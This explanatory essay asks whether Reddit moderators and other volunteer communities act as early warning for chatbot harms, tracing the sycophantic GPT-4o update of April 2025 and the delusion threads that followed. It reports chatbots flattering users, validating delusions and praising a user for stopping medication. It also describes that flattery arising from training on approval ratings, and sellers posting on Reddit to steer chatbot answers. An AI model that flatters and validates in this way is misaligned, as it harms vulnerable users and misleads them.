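# Volunteer online communities as an early-warning system for AI harms

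## What volunteer communities do, and how AI harms reach them

A volunteer online community is a forum, chat group or shared project run by its unpaid members. Some of them are moderators, who set rules, remove posts and ban accounts. People who use AI chatbots discuss them in these communities, as do their relatives and friends. Harm from a chatbot can therefore come to light there before its developer or any regulator has acted. The question is whether these communities should count as part of AI oversight, alongside developers' monitoring and the work of public authorities.

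In June 2025, 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* reported one case on r/accelerate, a pro-AI subreddit (a separately run forum on Reddit). According to Latin Times (2025), r/accelerate began as an alternative to larger technology forums that had grown more sceptical of AI. Its moderators announced that they had been "quietly banning" people who believed that, with a chatbot's help, they had made a great discovery, created a god or become one. They reported over 100 bans and an "uptick" that month. One moderator blamed large language models, the systems behind chatbots, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" ("glazing" is slang for heavy flattery).

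The announcement is somewhat more credible because a forum of AI enthusiasts had little reason to make chatbots look dangerous. But the moderators were judging strangers' mental state from their posts, and the number of bans doesn't show how common the harm is. They took their name for the condition, "Neural Howlround", from a self-published paper that had not been peer reviewed.

### Sycophancy and AI-associated delusions

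The technical name for the flattery the moderator complained about is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user, even when the user is wrong or at risk. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. The company said, in a statement quoted by Latin Times, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measures of immediate approval will miss the harm that a pleasing answer can do over weeks. Tangermann's *ChatGPT Users Are Developing Bizarre Delusions* quotes a Reddit user with schizophrenia, stable on medication, who wrote that if psychosis returned, ChatGPT "would still continue to affirm me".

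AI-associated delusions are delusional beliefs that arise or worsen during heavy chatbot use. The term does not imply that the chatbot use caused the delusions. A person may become unwell because of the conversations, talk to a chatbot all night because they are already unwell, or both. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis" or "chatbot psychosis", which is not a recognised clinical diagnosis (CommunityNews, *Chatbot Psychosis*).

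The researcher Morrin told Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that the themes of these beliefs follow long-standing types of delusion, and that people previously believed radios listened to them or satellites spied on them. Unlike a radio, a chatbot replies, shows signs of empathy and reinforces the belief, and the user returns with a stronger version of it. *Delusions by design?*, a 2025 paper by twelve doctors and other experts, similarly argues that chatbots "may mirror, validate or amplify" delusional content, particularly in users already vulnerable to psychosis (quoted in Dazed, 2025). This argument describes a plausible mechanism but does not establish how often it operates.

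### How a forum such as Reddit is governed

Reddit has two layers of rules. Paid employees, whom the company calls admins, enforce a site-wide Content Policy. Volunteer moderators write and enforce additional rules for each subreddit. In a report required by California law, Reddit (2024) stated that moderators carry out most community moderation without the company's involvement.

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) collected 67,545 unique local rules from 5,225 communities. In *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2025) searched subreddit rules in the summer of 2023, when chatbots were new, and found that only 4% of subreddits had a rule about AI, compared with 20% of the largest 1%. The fifteen moderators they interviewed wanted such rules to keep out poor or inauthentic AI-written posts and to limit their own workload. Nobody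 had asked the moderators to detect harm to the person behind the post. Earlier work by the same researchers found that communities for social support, where a person in trouble may well seek help, were less likely than others to have AI rules.

Reddit's User Agreement describes moderating as "an unofficial, voluntary position" and forbids moderators to present themselves as acting for the company. They may not make an agreement with a third party on behalf of their subreddit without Reddit's written approval, and they may use non-public information only in their work as moderators. On a plain reading, an AI developer would need Reddit's consent to arrange regular reports from r/accelerate, and moderators might not be allowed to share the subreddit's private records at all. Reddit's admins can also overturn a moderator's decision or remove the moderator for any reason.

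In September 2025 Reddit went further and announced that nobody could moderate more than five subreddits with over 100,000 monthly visitors. Reddit estimated that this affected 0.1% of active moderators (Harding, 2025, *Mods react as Reddit kicks some of them out again*), but these were the people best placed to compare what was happening in several large communities at once.

Moderators have four main tools:

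- Removal takes a single post or comment out of view and leaves its author free to write another.
- A ban shuts an account out of one subreddit, for a set time or for good. Reddit sends the banned person a message with the reason that the moderator typed in. According to the how-to guide *Ban a User from a Subreddit*, the moderator can add a separate note that only moderators and Reddit staff see.
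- A shadow ban lets the account go on posting while other members do not see the posts. Some forum software has a setting for it. The instructions in Games2Gether's *How to shadowban a user*, written for a video-game community, make the restriction permanent unless someone chooses an end date, and hide the person's earlier posts as well.
- An automatic filter removes posts that match a pattern, such as a particular word or link, without waiting for a moderator.

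By Reddit's count, moderators removed over 81 million posts and comments from July to December 2025, 68.6% of them through automated systems. They removed the other 25 million or so by hand, nearly 140,000 a day. Automation makes it harder to learn from moderators about what gets posted, because people may never read the posts that filters remove.

The r/accelerate moderators announced bans, and an ordinary ban notifies the person banned, so "quietly" most likely meant that they did not tell the rest of the forum until the announcement. Neither Latin Times nor EnterpriseAM's *The dark side of AI flattery* records whether the ban messages gave the real reason or suggested where to find help, which matters to whether such bans are right. Neither mentions a report to OpenAI, Reddit's admins or a regulator. Reddit staff could have read the notes attached to the bans, but they would have needed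 a reason to look. The information is known to have left the forum through the moderators' public post, and then through the press.

Other moderators have complained to organizations that could act. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a debating forum, told their members that university researchers had run hidden AI accounts among them. They also complained to the university that the study was unethical and urged it not to publish the results, The Washington Post (2025) reported. Moderators of health forums objected publicly when Reddit Answers, the site's own AI question-and-answer feature, suggested heroin for chronic pain. Reddit then changed the feature to meet some of their concerns, according to Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin*. It was clear in both cases whom to complain to, but the moderators of r/accelerate were dealing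 with chatbots made by companies that had no part in running the forum.

### Users, bystanders, moderators and maintainers

People meet AI harms in these communities from four positions, and each gives a different view.

Users who report their own harm know the most about it, including which chatbot they used, for how long, and what it told them. Michigan Public (2026) described a support group in which members share such experiences, most of them with ChatGPT and some with Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. One member, James, recalled the time "when I thought I was communicating with a digital god". First-hand reports like his tend to come late, because someone in the grip of a delusion sees nothing to report, or reports a discovery instead.

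Bystanders can notice harm sooner. In the spring of 2025, partners and relatives described on Reddit how people close to them had changed. *Rolling Stone* gathered accounts from them, which Tangermann summarised. One woman wrote on r/ChatGPT that her husband believed the chatbot was giving him "the answers to the universe". EnterpriseAM relayed her account that he had first used it to organise his daily schedule and had changed within weeks. A spouse sees the change in behaviour clearly but may know little about the conversations, and even less about what the person's health would have been without them.

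A bystander may also be a stranger who goes looking for cases. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on users who came to believe that they had "awakened" a chatbot, Adele Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a surge from the start of April. Because the surge came before the late-April update that was usually blamed, Lopez suspected a change to ChatGPT on 27 March instead. The work is useful but limited, because one person chose the accounts and decided which of them fitted, and the date of a post doesn't show when the trouble began.

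Moderators see posts from many members, including posts that nobody else will see. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, is a good example, although its core moderators are paid staff. In 2025 one of them, Raemon, wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about a conscious or "emergent" being they said they had discovered in a chatbot. A colleague's count showed that Raemon was right about the increase but had overestimated the number. The average was about 8 a day in the latest month, up from below 1 at an earlier point.

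The cause of the rise was less clear. In the discussion under Raemon's post, a commenter reported spending twenty minutes asking several chatbots where to publish such a text, and all of them suggested LessWrong. Some of the rise may therefore have come from chatbots sending people to the site, in addition to any growth in the number of people with these beliefs. Eight months later such posts had become much rarer, and AI-written research that looked more plausible was arriving in their place. LessWrong's public *Moderation Log* lists rejected posts with the reason for each, so outsiders can check the moderators' impressions against the posts themselves, whereas the r/accelerate announcement gave them no way to check its claims.

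Moderators also notice patterns unrelated to mental health. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum for people who experiment on their own bodies, said that sellers of peptides and hormone therapy had been posting covertly in the hope that chatbots would pick up the posts and repeat them as answers. Their account appeared in 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. A reader of any single post would have had trouble seeing the pattern.

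Volunteer maintainers look after a shared project, such as free software, and decide which contributions to accept. They receive AI output directly, as code or text to review, often from people they have never met. On the discussion board of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools, a thread called *Our AI policy vs code of conduct and vs reality* collected complaints that contributors who rely on AI take up reviewers' time and give little back. Maintainers are well placed to recognise bad AI output, but they learn almost nothing about how chatbots affect their users.

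### The oversight system and the terms of detection

The oversight system is everything meant to find and correct harm from an AI system in use: the developer's monitoring, incident reports, outside researchers, regulators and courts. All of these dealt with AI-associated delusions in 2025, at different speeds. In March a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. Hers was one of seven complaints that linked chatbots to delusions or paranoia, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*. In August the family of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which responded that it had added safeguards for users in distress. More lawsuits followed in November. Volunteer communities don't have developers' records of conversations and can't compel evidence as courts can, but they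 may be able to notice harms sooner.

A few terms help to judge whether volunteer communities give early warning of AI harms. For example, suppose a forum normally receives two posts a week from people who think a certain chatbot has become conscious. The developer updates the chatbot on 1 March, and in the week ending 14 March the forum receives fourteen such posts. The jump is a signal, which is a pattern in reports or posts that suggests a harm and calls for investigation but doesn't prove the harm. Lead time is the time between a signal becoming available and the first public action by the developer or a regulator, so if the developer first acts publicly on 4 April, the lead time is 21 days. If an investigation finds that one prankster wrote twelve of the fourteen posts, the signal was a false alarm, meaning that it did not reflect a real harm.

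False alarms take time to check, and they can also shut out people who are mistaken for machines. Aphyr, who helps run a small social media server and has to screen out applications written by AI, wrote in a passage that Willison quoted that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

The remaining term is the denominator, the number of people exposed. If the fourteen posts come from fourteen different people and the chatbot has 14,000 users, at least one user in a thousand is affected. If it has 14 million, the posts account for one in a million. Forum members can count posts, but they rarely know how many people use the product. OpenAI does know, and Michigan Public reported its estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or 700 in every million, show possible signs of mania or psychosis. The estimate includes people who would have shown these signs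 without a chatbot.

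## Three views on giving communities a part in oversight

People who agree that forum members sometimes notice an AI harm first can still disagree about what should follow. Some want community reports to enter the formal oversight system, where someone has to consider them. Others want developers and regulators to read what communities write, without giving moderators any official duty. A third group would keep oversight with the organisations that hold the conversation records, have the money to study them and are legally accountable. Only the first view has a full published defence, and it deals more with reports from individuals than with communities. Supporters of the other two have to draw on work about related subjects, such as forum moderation and public participation in design.

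### Community reports inside the formal system

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) make the published case for giving communities a part in oversight in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*. They propose that anyone affected by an AI system should be able to report a bad experience to a body that pools the reports and acts on the patterns it finds. One practical reason they give is that developers test for the failures they have thought of, while hundreds of millions of people use chatbots in ways no tester had in mind. After the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, some users complained that ChatGPT had become worse at quantitative tasks. Others showed it endorsing flat-earth beliefs, or made up absurd prompts to see how far the flattery would go. A testing team could have tried any of these if it had thought of them.

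Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, make a similar claim about forums. Drawing on earlier research, they say forums "often function as early-warning sensors" for harms that developers and regulators acknowledge only later. Their own study sorted 2,428 posts from the subreddits r/AIDangers and r/ChatbotAddiction by theme and emotion, which can't show who noticed a harm first. Their point that forum members interpret problems together is more useful to the case for communities. Someone alone with a chatbot may not know whether its behaviour is unusual. Dai and colleagues cite an experiment in which people examining an algorithm were unsure whether what they saw was harmful, especially when they didn't know how others had experienced it. Comparing experiences on a forum can settle some of that doubt before anyone files a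 report.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) comes from a team at Google, which develops chatbots. The team used a language model to pick out about 575,000 posts describing AI harms from 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. The team argues that product logs miss harm to third parties, worries about how companies use data, and the steps people take outside a product to protect themselves. About 8,500 of the posts described grief at the withdrawal of a companion chatbot, a type of harm with no direct equivalent in any expert list of AI harms that the team reviewed.

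These numbers are rough. Two researchers checked a sample of the posts the model had picked out and judged that 30% did not describe an AI harm. The team relied on a later sorting step to remove such posts. Rowe and colleagues also leave open whether users' anxieties predict later harms.

People who report harm can describe its effects on their lives as well as their conversations with the chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey responses from people who said that chatbot use had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 responses, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. The responses also covered effects on work, social life and health care, which a chat log would show only if the user mentioned them. Because the accounts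 were unverified and came from people who had chosen to report harm, the study presents its results as "preliminary signal detection" and draws no conclusion about how common such harm is or what causes it.

The other reason Dai and colleagues give is moral. Most research on "democratic AI" is about how the public might shape a system before its release, much as voters choose a government before it takes office. But an election is only one part of democracy. A government needs the consent of the governed, an idea Dai and colleagues connect with Locke and Rousseau, for as long as it rules. Citizens must therefore be able to object to its current actions in a way that affects what it does next, and ultimately to withdraw their consent. By analogy, people who live with an AI system should be able to raise problems together after its release, and its operators should have to take them seriously.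 A complaints form that nobody reads would not meet this standard, nor would a forum that developers are free to ignore.

The analogy is weaker for dissatisfied ChatGPT users, who can cancel a subscription far more easily than a citizen can leave a country. It works better for people who never chose the system. A loan applicant can't tell a bank to stop using an algorithm, and the woman who wrote on r/ChatGPT about her husband's beliefs could not withdraw consent on his behalf. Dai and colleagues would let such a scheme take reports from relatives and other non-users too. Product logs tend to miss these people's problems, which is a practical reason to include them in addition to the moral one.

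The argument gives less support to forums in particular. It implies that every affected person has a claim to be heard, whereas forum members are a self-selected group, and on Reddit they are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. They could use a public reporting channel like anyone else. To justify a special role for communities, supporters must also argue that members working together notice or understand more than they would separately.

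Official advice in California already partly supports giving communities a formal role in oversight. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written at the governor's request, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) examined how the state might govern the most capable AI models. They judged developers on their own "simply inadequate" to understand the technology's risks and harms fully. They suggested a system that would require developers to report harmful incidents and invite users to do so voluntarily. Moderators could then have a formal way to report what they saw without being obliged to use it, but someone would still need to be responsible for reading the reports.

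### Listening without deputising

Nobody has set out this position in full for AI harms, but research on how online communities govern themselves supplies much of the argument. Seering (2020), in *Reconsidering Community Self-Moderation*, revived a 1998 proposal by Johnson and Post, who were arguing against control by national governments. They wanted to divide the social internet into many groups, let each group make rules that mostly affect its own members, and let people who dislike the rules leave. Seering observed that a platform's administrators are often just as distant as governments from a particular group's circumstances, and questioned whether their control is efficient or legitimate. An AI developer is even further from those circumstances than a platform's administrators are. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) also argues that moderation can be more robust and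 legitimate when communities do it.

Volunteer moderators also already have enough people to answer to. Matias (2016), in *The Civic Labor of Online Moderators*, found that Reddit moderators had to satisfy the platform, their members and their fellow moderators, sometimes all at once. In July 2015, moderators shut down more than 2,200 subreddits in a dispute with Reddit, which gave in within hours. Some subreddits then censured or ejected moderators who had joined the protest without consulting members. Moderators who send members' stories to an AI company might face the same reaction.

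Trust would suffer most in groups where members disclose the most. Suppose a man in a support group writes late at night that a chatbot has told him he is a prophet, and the moderator must file a report. The next person in his position may decide not to write at all, so the group can't help and nobody outside learns of the case. *Trust and Friction* (2025), which is about communities' control over the flow of their information, notes that groups for intimate or marginalised experiences may want posts to stay inside a safe space. That supports the worry but doesn't show how many members would stop posting.

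Official duties can also change how volunteers see their work. In the 1990s the internet company America Online (AOL) had some 14,000 volunteers leading its chat rooms and other communities. As Matias recounts from earlier research, the company gradually formalised and controlled what they did, and some who had thought of their time as a gift came to see themselves as mistreated employees. They sued in 1999 and eventually won a settlement of $15 million. According to *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026), Reddit communities have already been drifting towards formal rules, partly because the platform sometimes forces them to. A duty to report would push them further in that direction.

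A volunteer who runs a small site may close it rather than take on a new legal duty. Computing's *Online Safety Act's obligations spark concern among small site owners* reported that LFGSS, a London cycling forum, had announced its closure because its administrator could not afford to comply with Britain's online safety law and thought the personal liability too high. The forum had around 50,000 monthly users and ran on donations of a few hundred pounds a month. The law does not concern reporting AI harms to developers, but the case shows how a volunteer may respond to a legal duty with heavy penalties.

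Supporters of this view can make communities sound more self-governing than they are. *Challenges in Restructuring Community-based Moderation* (2024) describes community governance as "polycentric", political economist Elinor Ostrom's term for rule-making on several levels, which fits Reddit's two layers of rules. Seering adds that members rarely have a say in moderators' decisions, and that in 2020 neither Reddit nor Facebook Groups had a feature for electing moderators. A moderator who refuses to share information may therefore not be doing what members want. Seering also reports that platform staff and volunteer moderators almost never work together on a specific problem, so some of the communities' apparent independence is simply a lack of contact with the platform.

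Developers could listen to communities without deputising them, as Rowe and colleagues did, asking nothing of moderators. But outsiders can read only what moderators leave up. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that monitoring could have detected growing emotional engagement with ChatGPT months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged it, but its data excluded deleted and removed posts. If moderators not only ban people with delusions but also take down their posts, research of this kind will miss some of the most telling evidence, and outsiders would need the moderators' help to recover it.

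Listening from outside does not avoid the problem of trust either. A member who would object to a moderator passing on a painful story might object just as much to a company collecting it. Rowe and colleagues accept that posting publicly is not consent to research, and they paraphrased their examples so that readers could not search for the originals.

### Keeping oversight with developers and authorities

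Anyone arguing for leaving oversight to developers, regulators and courts also has to piece the case together, partly from admissions by people who favour public reporting. Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that a developer running its own reporting scheme would have the fullest information, including the date of each update, and could change the product directly. An outside body would have little beyond the reports. The developer also knows how much the product is used, which is needed to turn a count of reports into a rate.

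Money matters because somebody has to read and investigate the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost one US agency billions of dollars over ten years. They also warn that starting with overly broad reporting criteria risks "drowning signal in noise", and an open invitation to every forum would be very broad. Companies also have legal duties, which a court can enforce by ordering them to produce records or pay damages. A moderator who misses a warning can simply resign, and it would be hard to say that anyone was responsible for a failure of oversight.

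The moral part of the case concerns unpaid work. Matias writes that platforms reduce their labour costs and limit their legal liability by delegating moderation to volunteers. AI developers could gain in the same way if forums did part of their monitoring for free. Volunteers from the campaign group Women, Action, and the Media did similar work for Twitter, reviewing reports of harassment and taking cases to the company. Some critics said Twitter should be paying for this work.

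Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) apply this criticism to AI in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They argue that users already do much unacknowledged work for AI systems, such as labelling data and coping with errors, and that companies should ask for their consent, let them opt out and offer them compensation. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) supports involving users in testing algorithms, but warns that this can harm them if companies use their labour for purposes they did not want.

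A further suspicion is that developers would value communities mainly for appearances. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing", in which an organisation's decisions look legitimate because it invited the public to take part. *Power to the People?* (2022) predicts that new AI products will rely increasingly on participation to support claims that they are safe and responsible. Two of the staff interviewed for *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, brought up the term themselves. A developer might point to its partner forums as proof of oversight while changing nothing. This argument rests on incentives and on experience in other fields, so it identifies a risk but does not show that AI developers have used forums in this way.

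Relying on communities may also favour the complaints that spread most easily. The flattery caused by an OpenAI update in April 2025 was easy to show in a funny or alarming screenshot, it seemed to affect all kinds of users, and likes and reposts on Twitter showed how many people agreed. OpenAI reversed the update after about a week. Reddit threads from around the same time, in which people described spiritual delusions, did not lead to such a quick correction. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the delusions were harder to fix, and partly because Reddit presents individual stories, which are weaker evidence of a pattern. They concede that many serious faults affect few people and would never make a popular post.

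Loud demands from users can even push a developer towards causing harm. Rowe and colleagues recount that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested and the company brought the model back for a time. The study reasonably counts the protesters' distress as an AI harm, because a product decision caused it. But GPT-4o's flattery had caused the alarm in April. OpenAI could not have learned which harm was worse by counting angry posts.

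The weakness of leaving oversight to developers is that a company may not check its logs or publish what it finds. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that a developer has no obligation to fix a problem just because reports reveal it, and that a developer running its own reporting scheme could keep the results to itself. When Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, used volunteers' data to study YouTube's recommendations, YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. People who favour leaving oversight to developers can reply that regulators and courts, rather than volunteers, should keep developers honest. But regulators and courts need evidence from outside the company to do that, and users' reports are a cheap source of it.

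### Five questions in dispute

All three positions leave developers responsible for repairing their products. People who hold them disagree, or would give different weight to the answers, on five questions:

1. **How early do communities notice a harm?** A lead time of months would be a strong reason to give their reports a formal place. If forum members mostly repeat what newspapers and developers have already said, there is much less to gain.
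2. **What can moderators and maintainers recognise?** The moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed relied on slow and inaccurate methods even to spot AI-written text. Judging whether a chatbot has harmed the person behind a post is likely to be harder.
3. **Which harms never reach a public forum?** Some people are ashamed to post, and others, such as a rejected loan applicant, may not know that an AI system was involved. The more harm stays hidden in these ways, the more oversight has to depend on logs and legal powers.
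4. **How should communities treat troubled members?** Quiet exclusion may protect a forum, but it leaves the excluded person without an explanation or a referral to help, and can remove evidence as well. People may reasonably differ over whether moderators who practise it should have any part in oversight, or whether a part in oversight would give them a reason to stop.
5. **What can anyone fairly ask of unpaid people?** A moderator who chooses to pass on a warning is doing a favour. It is much harder to justify a duty to do so, or a developer's decision to depend on it.

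## Episodes in which users raised the alarm first

Cases with known dates best show how early users notice a harm. Three such cases concern GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, until August 2025 (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI withdrew a flattering version of the model within days of releasing it, took months to respond publicly to accounts of delusions, and then faced protests from users who wanted to keep the model.

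### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model to write more answers like those that score well. The scores can depend on whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI explained in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the new score and other changes had together weakened the main score that had been holding sycophancy in check.

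OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. The model did well on fixed sets of test questions and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. None of the checks specifically measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's rival Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI wrote that a few expert testers had found the model slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did identify the problem. The team thought the new version was too eager to validate users and opened an internal chat channel to discuss its sycophancy.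 OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it. If the employees' account is right, users were the first to raise the alarm publicly, but some employees had already noticed the problem.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When a Reddit user said he was going to stop taking his medication, it answered "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). On Sunday Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem on X. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

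The lead time was about two days, counting from the end of the rollout, but some people had complained before this update. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduced a post from 18 April that called ChatGPT "suddenly the biggest suckup I've ever met". Briefly's *Annoyed ChatGPT users complain about bot's relentlessly positive tone*, a short summary of press coverage, dates the first complaints to late March. Altman's statement supports the earlier date, because he blamed "the last couple of" updates and not only the newest. By that count, the lead time was about a month, and OpenAI acted only after releasing a worse version.

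It is hard to say how much the public complaints contributed to the decision to roll back the GPT‑4o update. OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend and might have reversed the update without the complaints. The company did thank "everyone who's spoken up about this" in its first notice about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

User feedback therefore helped cause the fault and expose it. A thumbs-up records that one person liked one answer when they read it. That person may not know that ChatGPT is calling other people geniuses too, and has little reason to distrust a compliment. On X and Reddit, people could compare answers and test ChatGPT with bad ideas, which made it obvious that the praise meant nothing. The A/B test had the same weakness as the rating buttons because it also measured what individual users liked. To learn about sycophancy from its users, a developer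 has to let them describe what went wrong as well as rate answers.

OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good, and in some cases to let volunteers try a new version first. It also accepted that real-world use would reveal problems its tests had missed, which is close to Dai and colleagues' practical argument for public reporting. None of the promised changes involved reading forums or working with their moderators.

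The rollback only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a version from late March that was also sycophantic, because reverting further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw the most conspicuously sycophantic version, but a milder one was again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day.

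### The delusion threads of spring 2025

OpenAI had received a warning of a more serious problem in March. Altman and other executives got a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and the company's chief strategy officer later said that the emails had put the behaviour "on our radar". The people who wrote them were delighted with ChatGPT, so a system that relied on complaints would have missed them.

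In the same month, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published research on how ChatGPT affected its users' well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though people who are already lonely or unwell may also use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months.

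The discussion on Reddit came after this, in an r/ChatGPT thread called "Chatgpt induced psychosis". The woman who started it, and who wrote about "the answers to the universe", was a 27-year-old teacher. She had read her partner's conversations and found the chatbot "talking to him as if he is the next messiah", according to the *Rolling Stone* report of 4 May that Mind Matters quotes. Many people replied with similar stories, in which a relative had received a sacred mission or believed they had brought the software to life. Tangermann noted that OpenAI had no response to the magazine's questions. In a thread on OpenAI's discussion board called *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user writing about the April rollback had also connected the flattery with messages such as "You are divine and chosen".

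Unlike the emails to Altman, the relatives' accounts described what the conversations were doing to someone's marriage or daily life, and their replies to one another showed that several families had seen the same thing. They did not establish how many people were affected or whether ChatGPT had made them ill.

OpenAI's public response came in stages from August:

- On 4 August it wrote that GPT-4o had, in rare instances, fallen short "in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The post, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), also introduced reminders to take a break. For over a month before that the company had sent reporters the same copy-pasted statement, according to Landymore, a journalist at the news site Futurism.
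- On 7 August it made GPT-5 the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas.
- On 26 August, in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), it said that recent cases of people in acute crisis had led it to publish more about its safety work sooner than planned. The lawsuit over a teenager's suicide dates from the same month.
- On 3 October it updated the default model again to recognise distress better, a date given in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).
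- On 27 October it published estimates of how many users showed signs of serious trouble. It also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for new models.

The first of these steps came 92 days after the *Rolling Stone* report. The lead time was about four months if measured from the surge of posts at the start of April, which Adele Lopez identified later. But OpenAI had received the emails in March, so much of that time reflects its slow response rather than earlier detection by the forum. The lead time also depends on what counts as the same harm. OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May had already named mental health and emotional over-reliance as concerns, but it did not mention delusions. If the post-mortem counts as the first public action on the problem, the lead time is much shorter.

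### Why the delusions took longer to address

Several facts support Dai and colleagues' explanation that the flattery was easier to reverse than the delusions and easier to show in a post. They point out that many of the delusions had been developing for weeks, so undoing an update from late April could not have ended them. The flattery was also easy to verify, because anyone could type a terrible business plan into ChatGPT and read the reply, whereas nobody could check a stranger's account of her partner's conversations this way.

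The type of evidence probably mattered more than the difference between X and Reddit that Dai and colleagues point to. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, the medication reply appeared on Reddit as a screenshot, and BBC News reported it. A screenshot of one alarming answer can spread from either site, but it can't show a delusion that grew over hundreds of messages.

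The delusions were also rare enough for ordinary product testing to miss. At the 0.07% rate that OpenAI estimated for possible signs of psychosis or mania, a test with 10,000 users would include about seven such people. An increase of two or three would be easy to overlook among thousands who preferred the new answers. Such rare cases are hard to measure even for a company looking for them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

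OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. The company therefore had disturbing stories but did not know how many people they represented, although it alone held the conversations it could have used to find out.

Some remedies were simple. Researchers had proposed one of them, a reminder to take a break, around March. OpenAI could also have gone back to a version of GPT-4o from before the March update, but it wanted to keep the gains in mathematics and coding. Either step might have done little for someone already convinced that he was a prophet. Still, the delay came partly from choices about priorities, which the explanation from Dai and colleagues leaves out. Better pooling of Reddit posts would have given OpenAI stronger evidence, but the company would still have had to decide that fixing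 the problem was worth some lost performance or less use of the product.

In August 2025, OpenAI explicitly addressed the delusions in a publication, which Dai and colleagues had seen no reason to expect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company pieced the problem together from the MIT study, the April failure, users' emails and reports of troubling conversations online. Journalists also did some of the pooling of cases that was missing on Reddit. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died.

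The later changes seem to have helped. Mental health experts judged that the October model gave 39% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. However, OpenAI ran the evaluation itself and defined what counted as a good answer, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### The protests over losing GPT-4o

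When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users without warning. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the model as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from those days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden loss "a huge blow". Another, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui".

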